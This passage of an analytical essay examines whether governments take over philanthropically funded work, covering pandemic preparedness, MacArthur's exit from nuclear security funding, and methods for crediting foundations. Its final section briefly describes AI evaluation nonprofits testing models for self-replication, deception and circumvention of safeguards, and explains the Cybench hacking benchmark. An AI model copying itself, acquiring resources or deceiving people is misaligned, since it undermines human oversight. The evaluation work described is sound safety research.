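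Federal research grants had also supported some of the basic science, and private investors had backed Moderna since 2010. Reich argues that foundations can take risks that elected governments avoid, but DARPA exists to take such risks, and defence gives politicians a popular reason to pay for them. Foundations have less of an advantage where an agency like DARPA already works on the problem.

### What remained in 2025 and 2026

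In 2022 Congress created a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which gave the government something like the central leadership the biodefence commission had wanted. The office had 15 employees in 2024 but two in 2026, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* reported that departures in the summer of 2025 had left the White House with no senior official for pandemics, biosecurity or biodefence. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* still called for the White House to rebuild that capacity.

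The health department's preparedness agency has survived, and in October 2026 it was seeking new members for the board that advises it on biological threats (ASPR, *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness*, 2026).

In May 2025, just as the rule on buying synthetic DNA was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They missed the deadline. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. It had already cancelled its support for Moderna's pandemic flu vaccine. CEPI later agreed to put up to $54 million into a trial of that vaccine, replacing some of the money the department had withdrawn.

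Foreign aid has shrunk as well. USAID, the agency behind the $400 million programme that Rockefeller's evaluators had claimed as a success, has closed. In 2026 the United Kingdom cut health aid the most, while Japan increased its health aid, according to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026). The Pandemic Fund planned to run for eight years (Pandemic Fund, 2023), so it still has some years left.

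NTI and its partners published a new index for Africa in July 2026. GHS Index's *AHS Index 2026 In Brief* (2026) reported that the average score had risen from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5, but allAfrica's *Africa's Health Defenses Have Improved but Its Funding Has Not* (2026) reported that funding for this work had not kept up. In October, African diplomats and American officials met at NTI to discuss how to use the results. The Gates Foundation pays for the index, according to NTI's *Africa Health Security Index*, so governments were still relying on private money to measure their preparedness seven years after the first edition.

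## A funder that left without a public successor: MacArthur and nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, which helped pay for the research behind the Nunn-Lugar Act, funded work on nuclear security for nearly forty years and then stopped. No government took over its grants. Congress still pays to secure nuclear material, but MacArthur mostly funded researchers, campaigners and unofficial diplomats outside government.

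The MacArthur Foundation began working on global security in 1984, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. The foundation reports in *Nuclear Challenges* that it provided $460 million over three decades, or about $15 million a year.

### A bet on ending bomb material

In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear weapons one of its four "Big Bets", time-limited programmes meant to transform a field. The world's nuclear arsenals had shrunk from 70,000 weapons at the height of the Cold War to under 16,000, but countries still held enough highly enriched uranium and plutonium to make tens of thousands more. MacArthur now aimed to end production of these materials and eliminate the stockpiles.

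MacArthur planned for its grants to produce policy ideas, train specialists and bring experts and officials together. By 2025 this work would help stabilize the nuclear regime (the treaties, agreements and habits that restrain countries from building weapons). A stable regime would then allow governments to negotiate an agreement on bomb material by 2030. MacArthur could pay for the first step, but the later ones depended on governments, including those of the nine countries with nuclear weapons.

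The plan looked more reasonable in 2015 than it did soon afterwards. Many countries had given up some or all of their nuclear material during Barack Obama's presidency. Under Donald Trump, the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran and two arms control agreements that included Russia. In 2017 MacArthur put more money into defending the remaining agreements but otherwise kept to its plan.

### The midpoint review

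MacArthur hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to check its progress. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) reports $100.8 million in grants to 88 organizations by June 2020. *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, from the Arms Control Association, a grantee, gives totals of $104 million and 87 organizations.

The reviewers called a gain palliative if it slowed a decline, stabilizing if it prevented further decline and transformative if it changed the direction of events. Most of the gains in protecting the nuclear regime were palliative. Grantees' proposals reached congressional staff and officials, and unofficial talks between countries continued while treaties collapsed. Grantees also contributed to some national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and American research into fueling submarines with uranium unsuitable for bombs.

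Negotiations on a global treaty to end production had not started, and the reviewers doubted that grantees could remove the obstacles. They found no clear "line of sight" from the grants to a stable regime by 2025 or an agreement by 2030, partly, they said, because private groups can offer advice and host discussions but can't make governments agree.

The review said the outlook might improve if the world changed and MacArthur revised its plan. It also listed useful work that grantees could still do, such as defending the Nonproliferation Treaty at its review conferences. At the end of 2020, MacArthur decided instead to leave the field.

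### The closing grants

MacArthur set aside about $30 million for a final round of grants. According to Kalionzes and Schlater's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, the foundation chose the last recipients in June 2022 and planned to make its last payments at the end of 2023, with projects finishing by mid-2024. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers nearly $26 million of this money.

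| Purpose | Amount | Recipients | Evaluators' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep core organizations going | $12.8 million | 10 | Good progress |
| Bring new people into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed progress |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Reduce the dangers of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some progress |

Half of this money went to work meant to renew the field, and much of that work would soon need another funder. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Two years was also a short time to produce serious research on deterrence. MacArthur's staff concluded that a foundation should start a programme with a concrete plan for ending it, as Rockefeller's health division once did.

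### How large the gap was

MacArthur had given about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, according to data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, expected to begin giving about $10 million a year. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Alexandra Toma (2022), who led the group, estimated the remaining gap at about $5 million a year. That was about a tenth of the $47 million a year that all private donors were giving.

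Others described a much larger loss. Matthew Bunn, who directed a Harvard programme that MacArthur supported, said the foundation had supplied "40 to 55 percent" of the world's non-government funding for nuclear policy (Bender 2021, *'A big blow'*, Politico).

Bunn was describing MacArthur's share before it left, while Toma was estimating the shortfall after new donors arrived. But the estimates differ even without Longview, since $15 million is 32% of $47 million. MacArthur's share depends heavily on what the total includes. An older estimate in GiveWell's *Nuclear security* counted about $30 million a year from major American foundations and left out the Nuclear Threat Initiative's budget of $17–18 million, most of which came from other sources. MacArthur's $15 million would be half of that narrower total. Estimates of MacArthur's own giving also vary, and Inside Philanthropy puts it at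 around $20 million a year after 2015.

Toma's estimate soon went out of date. Longview's $10 million a year was to come from the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. According to *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on an online forum about charitable giving, Longview had only about $500,000 to allocate to nuclear policy in 2023. That would leave a gap of $14.5 million, almost as much as MacArthur had been giving.

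The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?* lists yearly totals and uses the database of the funders' group as its measure.

| Year | Private funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

Single-year totals can be misleading because a foundation may award several years' money at once and some grants reach a database late. Recorded private funding fell from an average of $67.5 million a year in 2016–18 to $36.8 million a year in 2019–21. This drop of almost half came before MacArthur made its last payment, so MacArthur's departure can't explain the whole decline.

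The series ends in 2021. In 2023, Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* put total annual funding after MacArthur's withdrawal at about $30 million. Subtracting MacArthur's $15 million from Toma's $47 million gives a similar figure, $32 million, so the Founders Pledge number may not be an independent estimate.

Funders had been leaving the field for decades. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count showing that 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984, but only 25 did by 1994. The Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations withdrew in the 2000s.

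### What happened to the grantees

Small organizations were the most exposed. MacArthur was providing $400,000 of the Arms Control Association's $1.6 million budget. In an appeal to donors also called *'A big blow'*, Tierney (2021) explained that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation stood to lose $335,000 a year from a budget of about $1.2 million. Bunn's programme at Harvard relied on MacArthur for more than half its funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was much safer because MacArthur supplied only a small share of its budget.

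By 2024 nearly half of the ten core organizations in the closing round had found at least some replacement money. A couple thought they or the field were in crisis, most were anxious but hopeful, and a couple were confident. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was still publishing regularly in November 2026.

### Partial replacements

The largest new commitment came in April 2025, when Carnegie Corporation of New York organized a group of donors to fund nuclear work together. Its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie. The other donors were Longview, Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding organization PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reported that the group would distribute the money over two years. That is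 about $5 million a year, which would replace a third of MacArthur's grants.

The consortium chose 12 of nearly 500 applications in its first round, for grants worth $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). On the same day, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) listed 20 grants, eight of which were Carnegie's contributions to consortium projects. With those eight contributions counted only once, the two announcements total about $10.7 million. Roughly half of that is Carnegie's separate giving, which began long before MacArthur's exit, so little of that half replaces MacArthur's funding.

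The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, joined the consortium in January 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) opened another round in April.

The new money also comes with more conditions. The consortium's first grants paid for particular projects, such as estimating China's stock of bomb material or studying how to detect nuclear weapons in orbit. MacArthur had given some groups general support, which they could spend on salaries and rent. A group that replaces general support with a project grant takes on more work and may still be unable to pay its director.

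### Why no government took over

Governments had enough money to replace MacArthur's grants. Toma contrasts private giving with the $63.4 billion a year that the United States spends on its nuclear forces, more than 1,300 times as much. MacArthur's $15 million a year would have been well under 1% of the Energy Department's nonproliferation budget.

A better explanation is that much of the work loses its value or purpose if a government pays for it. Independent criticism is the clearest case. MacArthur's grantees pressed Congress to cut or cancel the Air Force's new intercontinental missile and to reverse the deployment of a low-yield submarine warhead. The Pentagon has no reason to fund a campaign against its own weapons, and a group that relied on Pentagon money would struggle to run one. Toma argues more generally that governments with the power to start a nuclear war need outsiders to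 check them.

Governments do pay for some criticism of themselves. GAO, Congress's auditor, can regularly find fault with federal programmes because it does not answer to the departments it examines. But GAO mostly examines whether programmes work and what they cost, and it does not campaign for the country to have fewer weapons.

Training is easier to hand over to the state, which already pays for a lot of it. In December 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, renewed a grant of $25 million over five years to a group of nine universities and six national laboratories led by the University of California, Berkeley (NNSA, 2025). In 2024 it awarded another $50 million over five years to two similar groups, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA grants nonproliferation-related funds to two university consortia* (2024). Together these grants are worth up to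 $15 million a year, as much as MacArthur used to give. But they pay for science and engineering and help supply the national laboratories with staff. MacArthur also paid to train people to question nuclear policy, although many of them later joined the government.

Unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track II, are the hardest of the three to judge. Retired officials and scholars from rival countries discuss subjects their governments can't or won't raise, and they can try out ideas without committing anyone to them. If a government pays for its side's delegation, the other side may treat every suggestion as an official offer, and a government that has publicly broken off relations may not want to pay at all. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* describes these talks as "conversations that governments need but struggle to initiate alone".

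Founders Pledge estimates that private donors give $1–4 million a year to such talks involving the United States, less than the nonproliferation account spends in a day. Yet a private grant of $200,000 rescued the only American-Chinese dialogue on strategic nuclear issues when it was close to collapse for lack of funds, according to Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*. In 2025 Founders Pledge also gave $250,000 to start talks among American, Russian and Chinese experts. Even the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress chartered to advise the government, received $350,000 from Carnegie in January 2026 for its unofficial talks with Russians.

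The record of 2025 and 2026 therefore fits the argument fairly well, since Washington renewed its technical grants while private donors supported criticism and talks. But the argument has limits, because governments have evidently been willing to pay for some of this work too. Persbo and Seyle, who work for one of the consortium's members, recall that many arms control groups turned to governments after the earlier foundations left, and that this public money later declined as well. A neutral country could also fund talks between two rivals without appearing to speak for either. Public support depends on current policy, though, so it is likely to shrink when a government loses interest in arms control, which is when outside critics have the most to say.

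This case counts against voluntary failure theory, which predicts that the state will pay when private money runs short. The theory works best when the state wants the same service as the charity, only on a larger scale. The US government wanted secure uranium, but it had much less reason to want a larger number of independent critics.

### Whether MacArthur should have stayed

MacArthur says in its defence that it had always meant its Big Bets to end. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, which covers all four programmes, summarizes the foundation's case that a funder that never closes a programme can't change with the times or support a wider range of grantees. The nuclear programme was the smallest of the four, at $130.2 million including the closing grants, compared with $458.7 million for climate.

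There was also a case for shaking up the field. The evaluators of the closing grants found that the same people had led it for decades and that it had built little public support. Toma, who regretted MacArthur's exit, thought some funders kept favourite groups on "philanthropic life-support", giving them enough money to survive but too little to achieve much.

The critics included two former MacArthur leaders. One of them, past president Robert Gallucci, called the decision "unwise and profoundly regrettable". Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association asked why the foundation didn't choose a more achievable goal. Kimball's objection is strong because the review had tested one very ambitious plan, which made it a good reason to drop that plan but a much weaker reason to stop funding nuclear security.

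In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst whose work MacArthur had funded, objected to the test itself. He wrote that nuclear dangers need constant management because nobody can eradicate them, and he considered every year without a nuclear disaster a success for the grants.

He was right about management, but his measure of success is too generous. Founders Pledge combined several estimates and put the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year, with wide uncertainty. At that rate, a year without nuclear war provides almost no evidence about whether the grants helped. James McKeon, who works on Carnegie's nuclear programme, told Axios that one could call every day without nuclear use a success, "But, of course, we want to be more specific than that."

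A more convincing reason to stay is that experts take years to train and officials listen to them only occasionally. MacArthur's reviewers were judging a period when the White House distrusted treaties, so outside advice had little chance of changing policy. In 1991, by contrast, Carter's team was ready when senators wanted help. Experts who leave the field while officials aren't listening may not be available when a government wants them. That is a reason for some funder to stay, though not necessarily MacArthur, and Carnegie has stayed.

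## How much of a government programme can be credited to a foundation

Benedict, Platz and Schlater, in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, count the Nunn-Lugar programme among the biggest policy successes of the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear grants, which have now ended. All three have worked for the foundation. In 2020 Carnegie Corporation of New York wrote that initiatives it had piloted led to the same programme. Both foundations paid for some of the research, so both claims could be partly true.

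Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so historians and evaluators have to infer it from documents, comparisons and the opinions of people who were there.

### Evidence that would otherwise be surprising

In process tracing, a researcher reconstructs the sequence of events and looks for evidence that fits one explanation better than the alternatives. To assess a grant's effect, the researcher asks how surprising each piece of evidence would be if the grant had made no difference.

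*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four ways evidence can test a claim. A claim must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing does not prove it. "Smoking gun" evidence strongly supports a claim, but its absence weakens the claim only a little. "Straw in the wind" evidence shifts the balance only slightly, and "doubly decisive" evidence settles the matter either way.

Later researchers have replaced these strict categories with probabilities, using Bayes' rule:

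new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the grant mattered ÷ chance of it if the grant did not).

The figures below are invented and start from even odds that the grant mattered.

| Test | Evidence | Chance of it if the grant mattered | Chance of it if not | New estimate if found | New estimate if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Officials attended the foundation's meetings | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
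| Hoop | Officials knew of the work before they decided | 99% | 50% | 66% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | The law copies the study's wording | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | Complete cabinet papers give the study as the reason | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

Foundations' histories often cite meetings that officials attended, but these are weak evidence of influence because officials attend many meetings. Doubly decisive evidence, which confirms one explanation and rules out the others, is rare in evaluations, according to BetterEvaluation, a website for evaluators.

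Comparing dates is a simple and useful way to test claims that a foundation's work led to a government programme. Benedict and colleagues place the conversations that laid the groundwork for Nunn-Lugar "around 1992", but President Bush signed the law in December 1991, so conversations held in 1992 could not have produced it. The date is probably a slip of memory, since MacArthur had supported seminars for members of Congress before the signing.

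The strongest evidence of influence in the earlier cases is that the Nunn-Lugar amendment contains wording from the Harvard study. This shows that the study contributed to the law's text, but not that the law would have failed without the study, because senators who had already decided to support the law would also have welcomed well-drafted findings.

Rival explanations can also be true together, as Collier pointed out in a 2019 addendum. Senators may have voted for Nunn-Lugar because of both the Harvard briefing and the news from Moscow, in which case evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

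### The other causes a grant needs

Contribution analysis assumes that a grant never works alone. An evaluator writes out the steps by which the grant was supposed to lead to a result, lists the other conditions that each step needed, and looks for evidence on all of them. Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* suggests combining the two methods by applying the tests from process tracing to these steps.

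The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Pew trusts spent $25 million over four years on 19 local coalitions that brought health care to homeless people in the United States. In 1987 Congress included the model in the McKinney Act, the first major federal law on homelessness in more than fifty years. Benjamin Soskis, the historian who studied Nunn-Lugar, found that advocates had been campaigning since the early 1980s for the government to act on homelessness, and that when they succeeded, the foundations had a working programme ready for it to copy.

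Soskis called the programme's influence on the law "undeniable". But Hassenfeld (2014) observed in *The First Case Study from Our History of Philanthropy Project* that a shorter account, in a list of 100 philanthropic successes, had made the foundations seem more important than the full study did. The foundations' pilot probably determined what the law contained, while the advocates did more to get a law passed at all.

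Neither method measures the size of an effect. Raimondo says in *Process Tracing* that the method can explain how and why a programme worked but not how much impact it had. Befani and Mayne aim only for "increasing our confidence" that there was an impact.

### Comparisons with other causes

Researchers usually estimate the size of a foundation's effect with a comparison group, as in studies of the Montana Meth Project. Nunn-Lugar has no such group because there was only one Soviet Union. The nearest comparison is the failed Nunn-Aspin plan, which differed from Nunn-Lugar in several other ways.

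In a 2011 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared two long campaigns backed by American foundations, one for health care reform and one for a "cap and trade" law to limit carbon emissions. Both had a great deal of money, support from some large businesses and a policy worked out in advance. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly "dumb luck".

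That pair of campaigns shows that money and preparation do not guarantee a law. To show that money was necessary, a researcher would need a similar cause without a funder, but these are hard to find because few people write about them.

Foundations also choose causes that seem likely to succeed. Atlantic Philanthropies had no programme in health care reform when it considered funding Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a campaign group. Atlantic's president became interested because he thought a Democratic victory in 2008 would create a historic opportunity. If funders often choose this way, the causes they support will succeed more often than others even if the grants have no effect.

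### What insiders can judge

Teles and Schmitt conclude that evaluating advocacy is a craft that depends on "trained judgment". They compare the evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who weighs incomplete reports from biased sources and knows which ones to trust. They recommend that a foundation judge its whole portfolio over the longest feasible period, and judge organizations by how well they adapt instead of asking whether one campaign produced one law.

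This is sensible advice for a foundation deciding whom to fund next. It is less helpful for dividing up the credit for an existing programme, and outsiders can't easily check the result. The people who know most about a campaign usually took part in it. Teles and Schmitt think people in a field generally know who does good work, but they admit that groups competing for the same money may judge each other too harshly and friends too generously.

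Soskis conducted 36 interviews about the 2010 health care law for *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act*. He found insiders most useful on the broadest question, whether philanthropy had helped the law pass. A member of HCAN's staff was certain that the law would have failed without the campaigns that philanthropy paid for, but found it "a little fuzzy" which of them had been critical. A former vice president of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation did not think anyone could separate one foundation's contribution from the rest.

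Soskis (2015), in *An Update on Open Philanthropy’s History of Philanthropy Project*, describes a paradox of evaluation. The more a law matters, the more people work on it, and the harder it is for any of them to prove that they made the difference. On this view, a foundation could more easily prove its influence on a minor regulation than on a law like Nunn-Lugar.

Testimony is more convincing from people who did not depend on the grants. The Pugwash conferences began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear disarmament. Some negotiators of the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests credited the conferences, and Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, a leading organizer, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views.

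The evidence about what would have happened without the donors is also unusually good. Karnofsky (2019) reports in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* that philanthropists provided most of the conferences' money and that the conferences were always short of it. The American group estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year and usually managed on about half that. If an organization kept asking for small sums and being refused, its few donors were probably hard to replace. Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, says he relied on a review of earlier histories and not on a detailed case study.

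### Counting programme-years

Putting judgements like these into numbers does not make them more reliable, but it does show which ones matter most. Suppose a foundation wants to know what a grant achieved over 20 years. If a programme has probability *p* of starting, and would start in year *s*, then

expected programme-years = *p* × (20 − *s*).

With the grant, the programme has a 90% chance of starting in year 1 and running for 19 years, or 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 expected programme-years. Without the grant, it has a 60% chance of starting in year 3 and running for 17 years, or 0.6 × 17 = 10.2. The grant therefore adds 6.9 expected programme-years, so the foundation can claim credit for about 40% of the 17.1.

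The result depends heavily on what the government would have done by itself.

| Without the grant | Programme-years without it | Added by the grant | Share of full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme never starts | 0 | 17.1 | 100% |
| 60% chance, year 3 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 40% |
| 60% chance, year 1 | 11.4 | 5.7 | 33% |
| 80% chance, year 3 | 13.6 | 3.5 | 20% |
| 90% chance, year 3 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 11% |
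| 90% chance, four months late | 16.8 | 0.3 | 2% |

In the last two rows, the grant makes the programme start earlier but no more likely to happen. The foundation's share falls to 11% for a two-year gain and 2% for a four-month gain. The share also shrinks the longer the programme lasts, because a two-year gain is always worth 1.8 programme-years, which is 22% of the total over 10 years but only 5% over 40.

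The 2% estimate of the foundations' contribution seems too low, even though four months is close to the likely delay if Congress had not passed Nunn-Lugar in 1991, because the calculation treats every year as equally valuable. The years just after the Soviet collapse may have been far more dangerous than later ones. Suppose each of the first two years is worth five times as much as a later year. A grant that brings the programme forward by two years then adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 units of value out of a total of 0.9 × (10 + 17) = 24.3, or 37% instead of 11%. Speed matters most when the danger is greatest at the start, as Soskis argued about Nunn-Lugar. It matters much less for a telescope that looks for asteroids, because the chance of an impact is about the same every year.

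A grant can be good value even if it deserves only a small share of the credit. If the programme costs $100 million a year and the grant cost $1 million, even the two-year gain brings $180 million of additional public spending. A foundation does not need to claim credit for the full $1.71 billion to justify the grant, though this leaves open whether the spending does any good.

### Several funders, one programme

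The credit that different foundations claim can add up to more than they achieved together. Suppose one foundation paid for a study, another paid for the meeting at which legislators heard about it, and the programme needed both to get its better odds. If either grant were missing, the forecast would fall to 10.2 programme-years, so each foundation can correctly claim to have added 6.9. Their claims total 13.8, twice the grants' combined effect.

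The opposite can also happen, when each foundation would have paid for everything had the other refused. Removing either one would then change nothing, so by the same reasoning neither added anything, even though the two together added 6.9. It is therefore safer to estimate the effect of all the private money before trying to divide the credit between foundations.

It is hard to divide credit for Nunn-Lugar because the foundations involved funded some of the same grantees. Soskis could not establish how much weight to give Carnegie, MacArthur or the W. Alton Jones Foundation. He also left open how their grants over the previous decade had shaped the field, because his sources gave little detail about them. MacArthur's $5 million grant to Brookings might look decisive in a history of MacArthur but minor in a history of Carnegie.

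### Who writes the history

Foundations and their grantees produce much of the evidence about what grants achieved. In his study of the health care law, Soskis found that several of the main histories, by scholars, journalists and politicians, gave philanthropy little credit. The accounts that gave it more came partly from HCAN's executive director and its Pennsylvania director, the two people Soskis relied on most. He also used an evaluation that Atlantic, HCAN's largest funder, had commissioned. He had trouble reaching congressional staff, so he could not check some of what HCAN and the foundations said about their dealings with lawmakers.

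Funders' histories also tend to credit funders with the public programme's achievements. Benedict and colleagues write that Nunn-Lugar deactivated more than 28,000 Russian warheads, almost four times the 7,514 that Senator Lugar counted in 2009. The larger figure may include weapons that Russia retired under arms treaties or for its own reasons.

Most failed campaigns are never written up. Teles and Schmitt think the great majority of campaigns fail, as the one for cap and trade did, but collections of case studies give the opposite impression. The best-known account of the foundations' role in Nunn-Lugar is case 67 in a casebook of philanthropic successes. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* is comparatively sceptical, but it also depends on philanthropic money, and most of the nine commissioned case studies it lists are about a law that passed, an organization that lasted or a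 price that fell.

A crisis can make a law look like the result of a foundation's grant. Suppose foundations pay for reports on 20 dangers, and two of the dangers turn into emergencies. Governments pass laws on those two, journalists rediscover the reports that predicted them, and hardly anyone remembers the other 18. The foundations would seem to have prompted both laws even if no official had read any of the reports.

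One way to judge a foundation's influence is to look at what officials did with the work before the emergency. Another is to check whether the response followed unusual details of the report, since a government in a hurry might well think of the obvious measures by itself.

Soskis sees a clear bias in the literature towards groups that made the final push for a law, over funders who had prepared the way. For Nunn-Lugar, several accounts describe two briefings in November 1991 in detail, but say much less about the years of meetings before them. A foundation can therefore get too little credit, particularly if it left the field before the law passed.

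Grantees who enter government create a different difficulty. Ashton Carter and William Perry, for example, wrote one of the main accounts of the 1991 meetings and praised Carnegie's president in it for his "knack" of bringing the right people together. They knew what had happened better than almost anyone, but they had little reason to play down their own research or the foundation that paid for it. Their statement that the senators' aides were already working on a similar plan is the most valuable, because it reduces their own importance.

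Michael Krepon, another grantee, began Arms Control Wonk's *The Gift of Giving* (2012) by warning that the post was "ridden with conflicts of interest". He then wrote that it was hard to think of a big success in arms control that had not started with academics or nonprofits working on grants. He may be right about where many of the ideas came from. But he later wrote that there had been no plan for loose Soviet weapons until researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Brookings developed one, which leaves out Nunn and Aspin's earlier plan.

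Officials' own interests can affect how much credit they give a foundation. The White House invited Atlantic's president to the signing of the health care law. When Atlantic's founder, Chuck Feeney, doubted that anyone could tell whether the grants had made a difference, the chairman of its board replied that the White House had been praising HCAN's work. But an administration has good reason to thank a foundation that put $26.5 million into a campaign for its main law. Government historians can instead give foundations too little credit, as the official history of the War on Poverty probably did.

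### The earlier cases compared

The ratings below are for the strength of the evidence that private work changed what governments did, not for the quality of the work. Evidence is strong if a document, institution or group of staff can be traced from the private project to the public one and the main rival explanation does not account for that link. It is moderate if the link is clear but the government might well have done much the same without the private work. It is weak if there is little more than similar aims and the fact that the private work came first.

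| Case | Strength of evidence | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie, MacArthur and Nunn-Lugar | Strong for the law's wording; moderate for its speed; weak for its existence | Nunn's own plan and the Soviet collapse |
| Rockefeller health campaigns | Strong for staff and methods; weak for the WHO's existence | Reforms already under way; the general creation of international agencies after 1945 |
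| Crop centres and CGIAR | Strong for the institutes governments took over; moderate for the amount of research | Cold War aid would have paid for crop research anyway |
| B612 and NEO Surveyor | Weak | The 2005 law and NASA's own designs |
| Gifts for the Rubin Observatory's mirrors | Moderate for speed | Federal agencies already wanted the telescope |
| CEPI | Moderate for speed and design; weak for its existence | Governments' alarm after the Ebola epidemic |
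| Pandemic grants before COVID-19 | Strong for a few products, such as Ready.gov; weak for overall spending | The anthrax letters, SARS and COVID-19 |
| MacArthur's nuclear grants after 2015 | Moderate for a few national decisions; weak for the treaty it wanted | Changes in governments' own policies |

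## From privately funded AI evaluations to government AI institutes

A few small nonprofits were testing advanced AI models before any government had staff who could. One was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, whose testing team was called ARC Evals. In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the team checked whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources, and found that it could not. ARC Evals later became a separate nonprofit, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, tests whether models deceive people. FAR.AI, founded in 2022, looks for ways around models' safeguards.

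Donors paid for most of this work. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was an early funder of Apollo, and METR has received money through the Audacious Project, a group of large donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. Coefficient Giving also funds the Georgetown centre, so these sources are less varied than they appear. The funding is also not purely charitable, because an association of AI companies supports the AI Safety Fund.

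The UK opened its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

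The two governments hired some of the nonprofits' people, used tests that donors had paid for, and gave some of the nonprofits work. Neither government took over a nonprofit, as Asian and African governments might once have taken over Rockefeller's crop centres.

### Researchers who became officials

Christiano made the most direct move from privately funded evaluations to a government institute. In April 2024 he became the US institute's head of AI safety, hired to design and run tests of advanced models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano* (2024). ARC Evals had been doing similar work with private money. But he had also led a team at OpenAI and helped develop a standard method of training models from human feedback, so the government might well have wanted him even if ARC had never existed.

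Rob Reich became a senior adviser in the same round of appointments (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Reich is the political theorist who described foundations' projects as auditions for adoption by the state.

Britain's AISI began as a taskforce inside a government department of about 1,500 civil servants. In June 2023 the department had only one researcher on advanced AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted a PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the taskforce included people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, and two charity-funded groups, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

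AISI's leaders mostly came from elsewhere.

| Leader | Role at AISI | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | University of Oxford |

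Donors also pay for training. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites two programmes the funder has supported. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced ones, and some of its alumni now work for the US government. BlueDot Impact's online courses have taught more than 4,500 people, including staff at AISI. This is only weak evidence of influence. When a course has thousands of students, a few are likely to end up at any new institute that hires people interested in the subject, and many might have applied anyway.

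### How Cybench works

Tests are easier to trace than careers because official reports name them. Cybench measures whether a model can break into computer systems. Percy Liang's group at Stanford University built it with funding from Open Philanthropy (Zhang et al.).

Cybench consists of 40 "capture the flag" challenges from four competitions for professional hackers. Each challenge hides a string of text, the flag, in a vulnerable system. The model receives a short description, some files and a virtual computer with standard hacking software. It enters a command, uses the result to choose the next one, and continues until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. A program then scores the answer 1 if it matches the flag and 0 if it doesn't.

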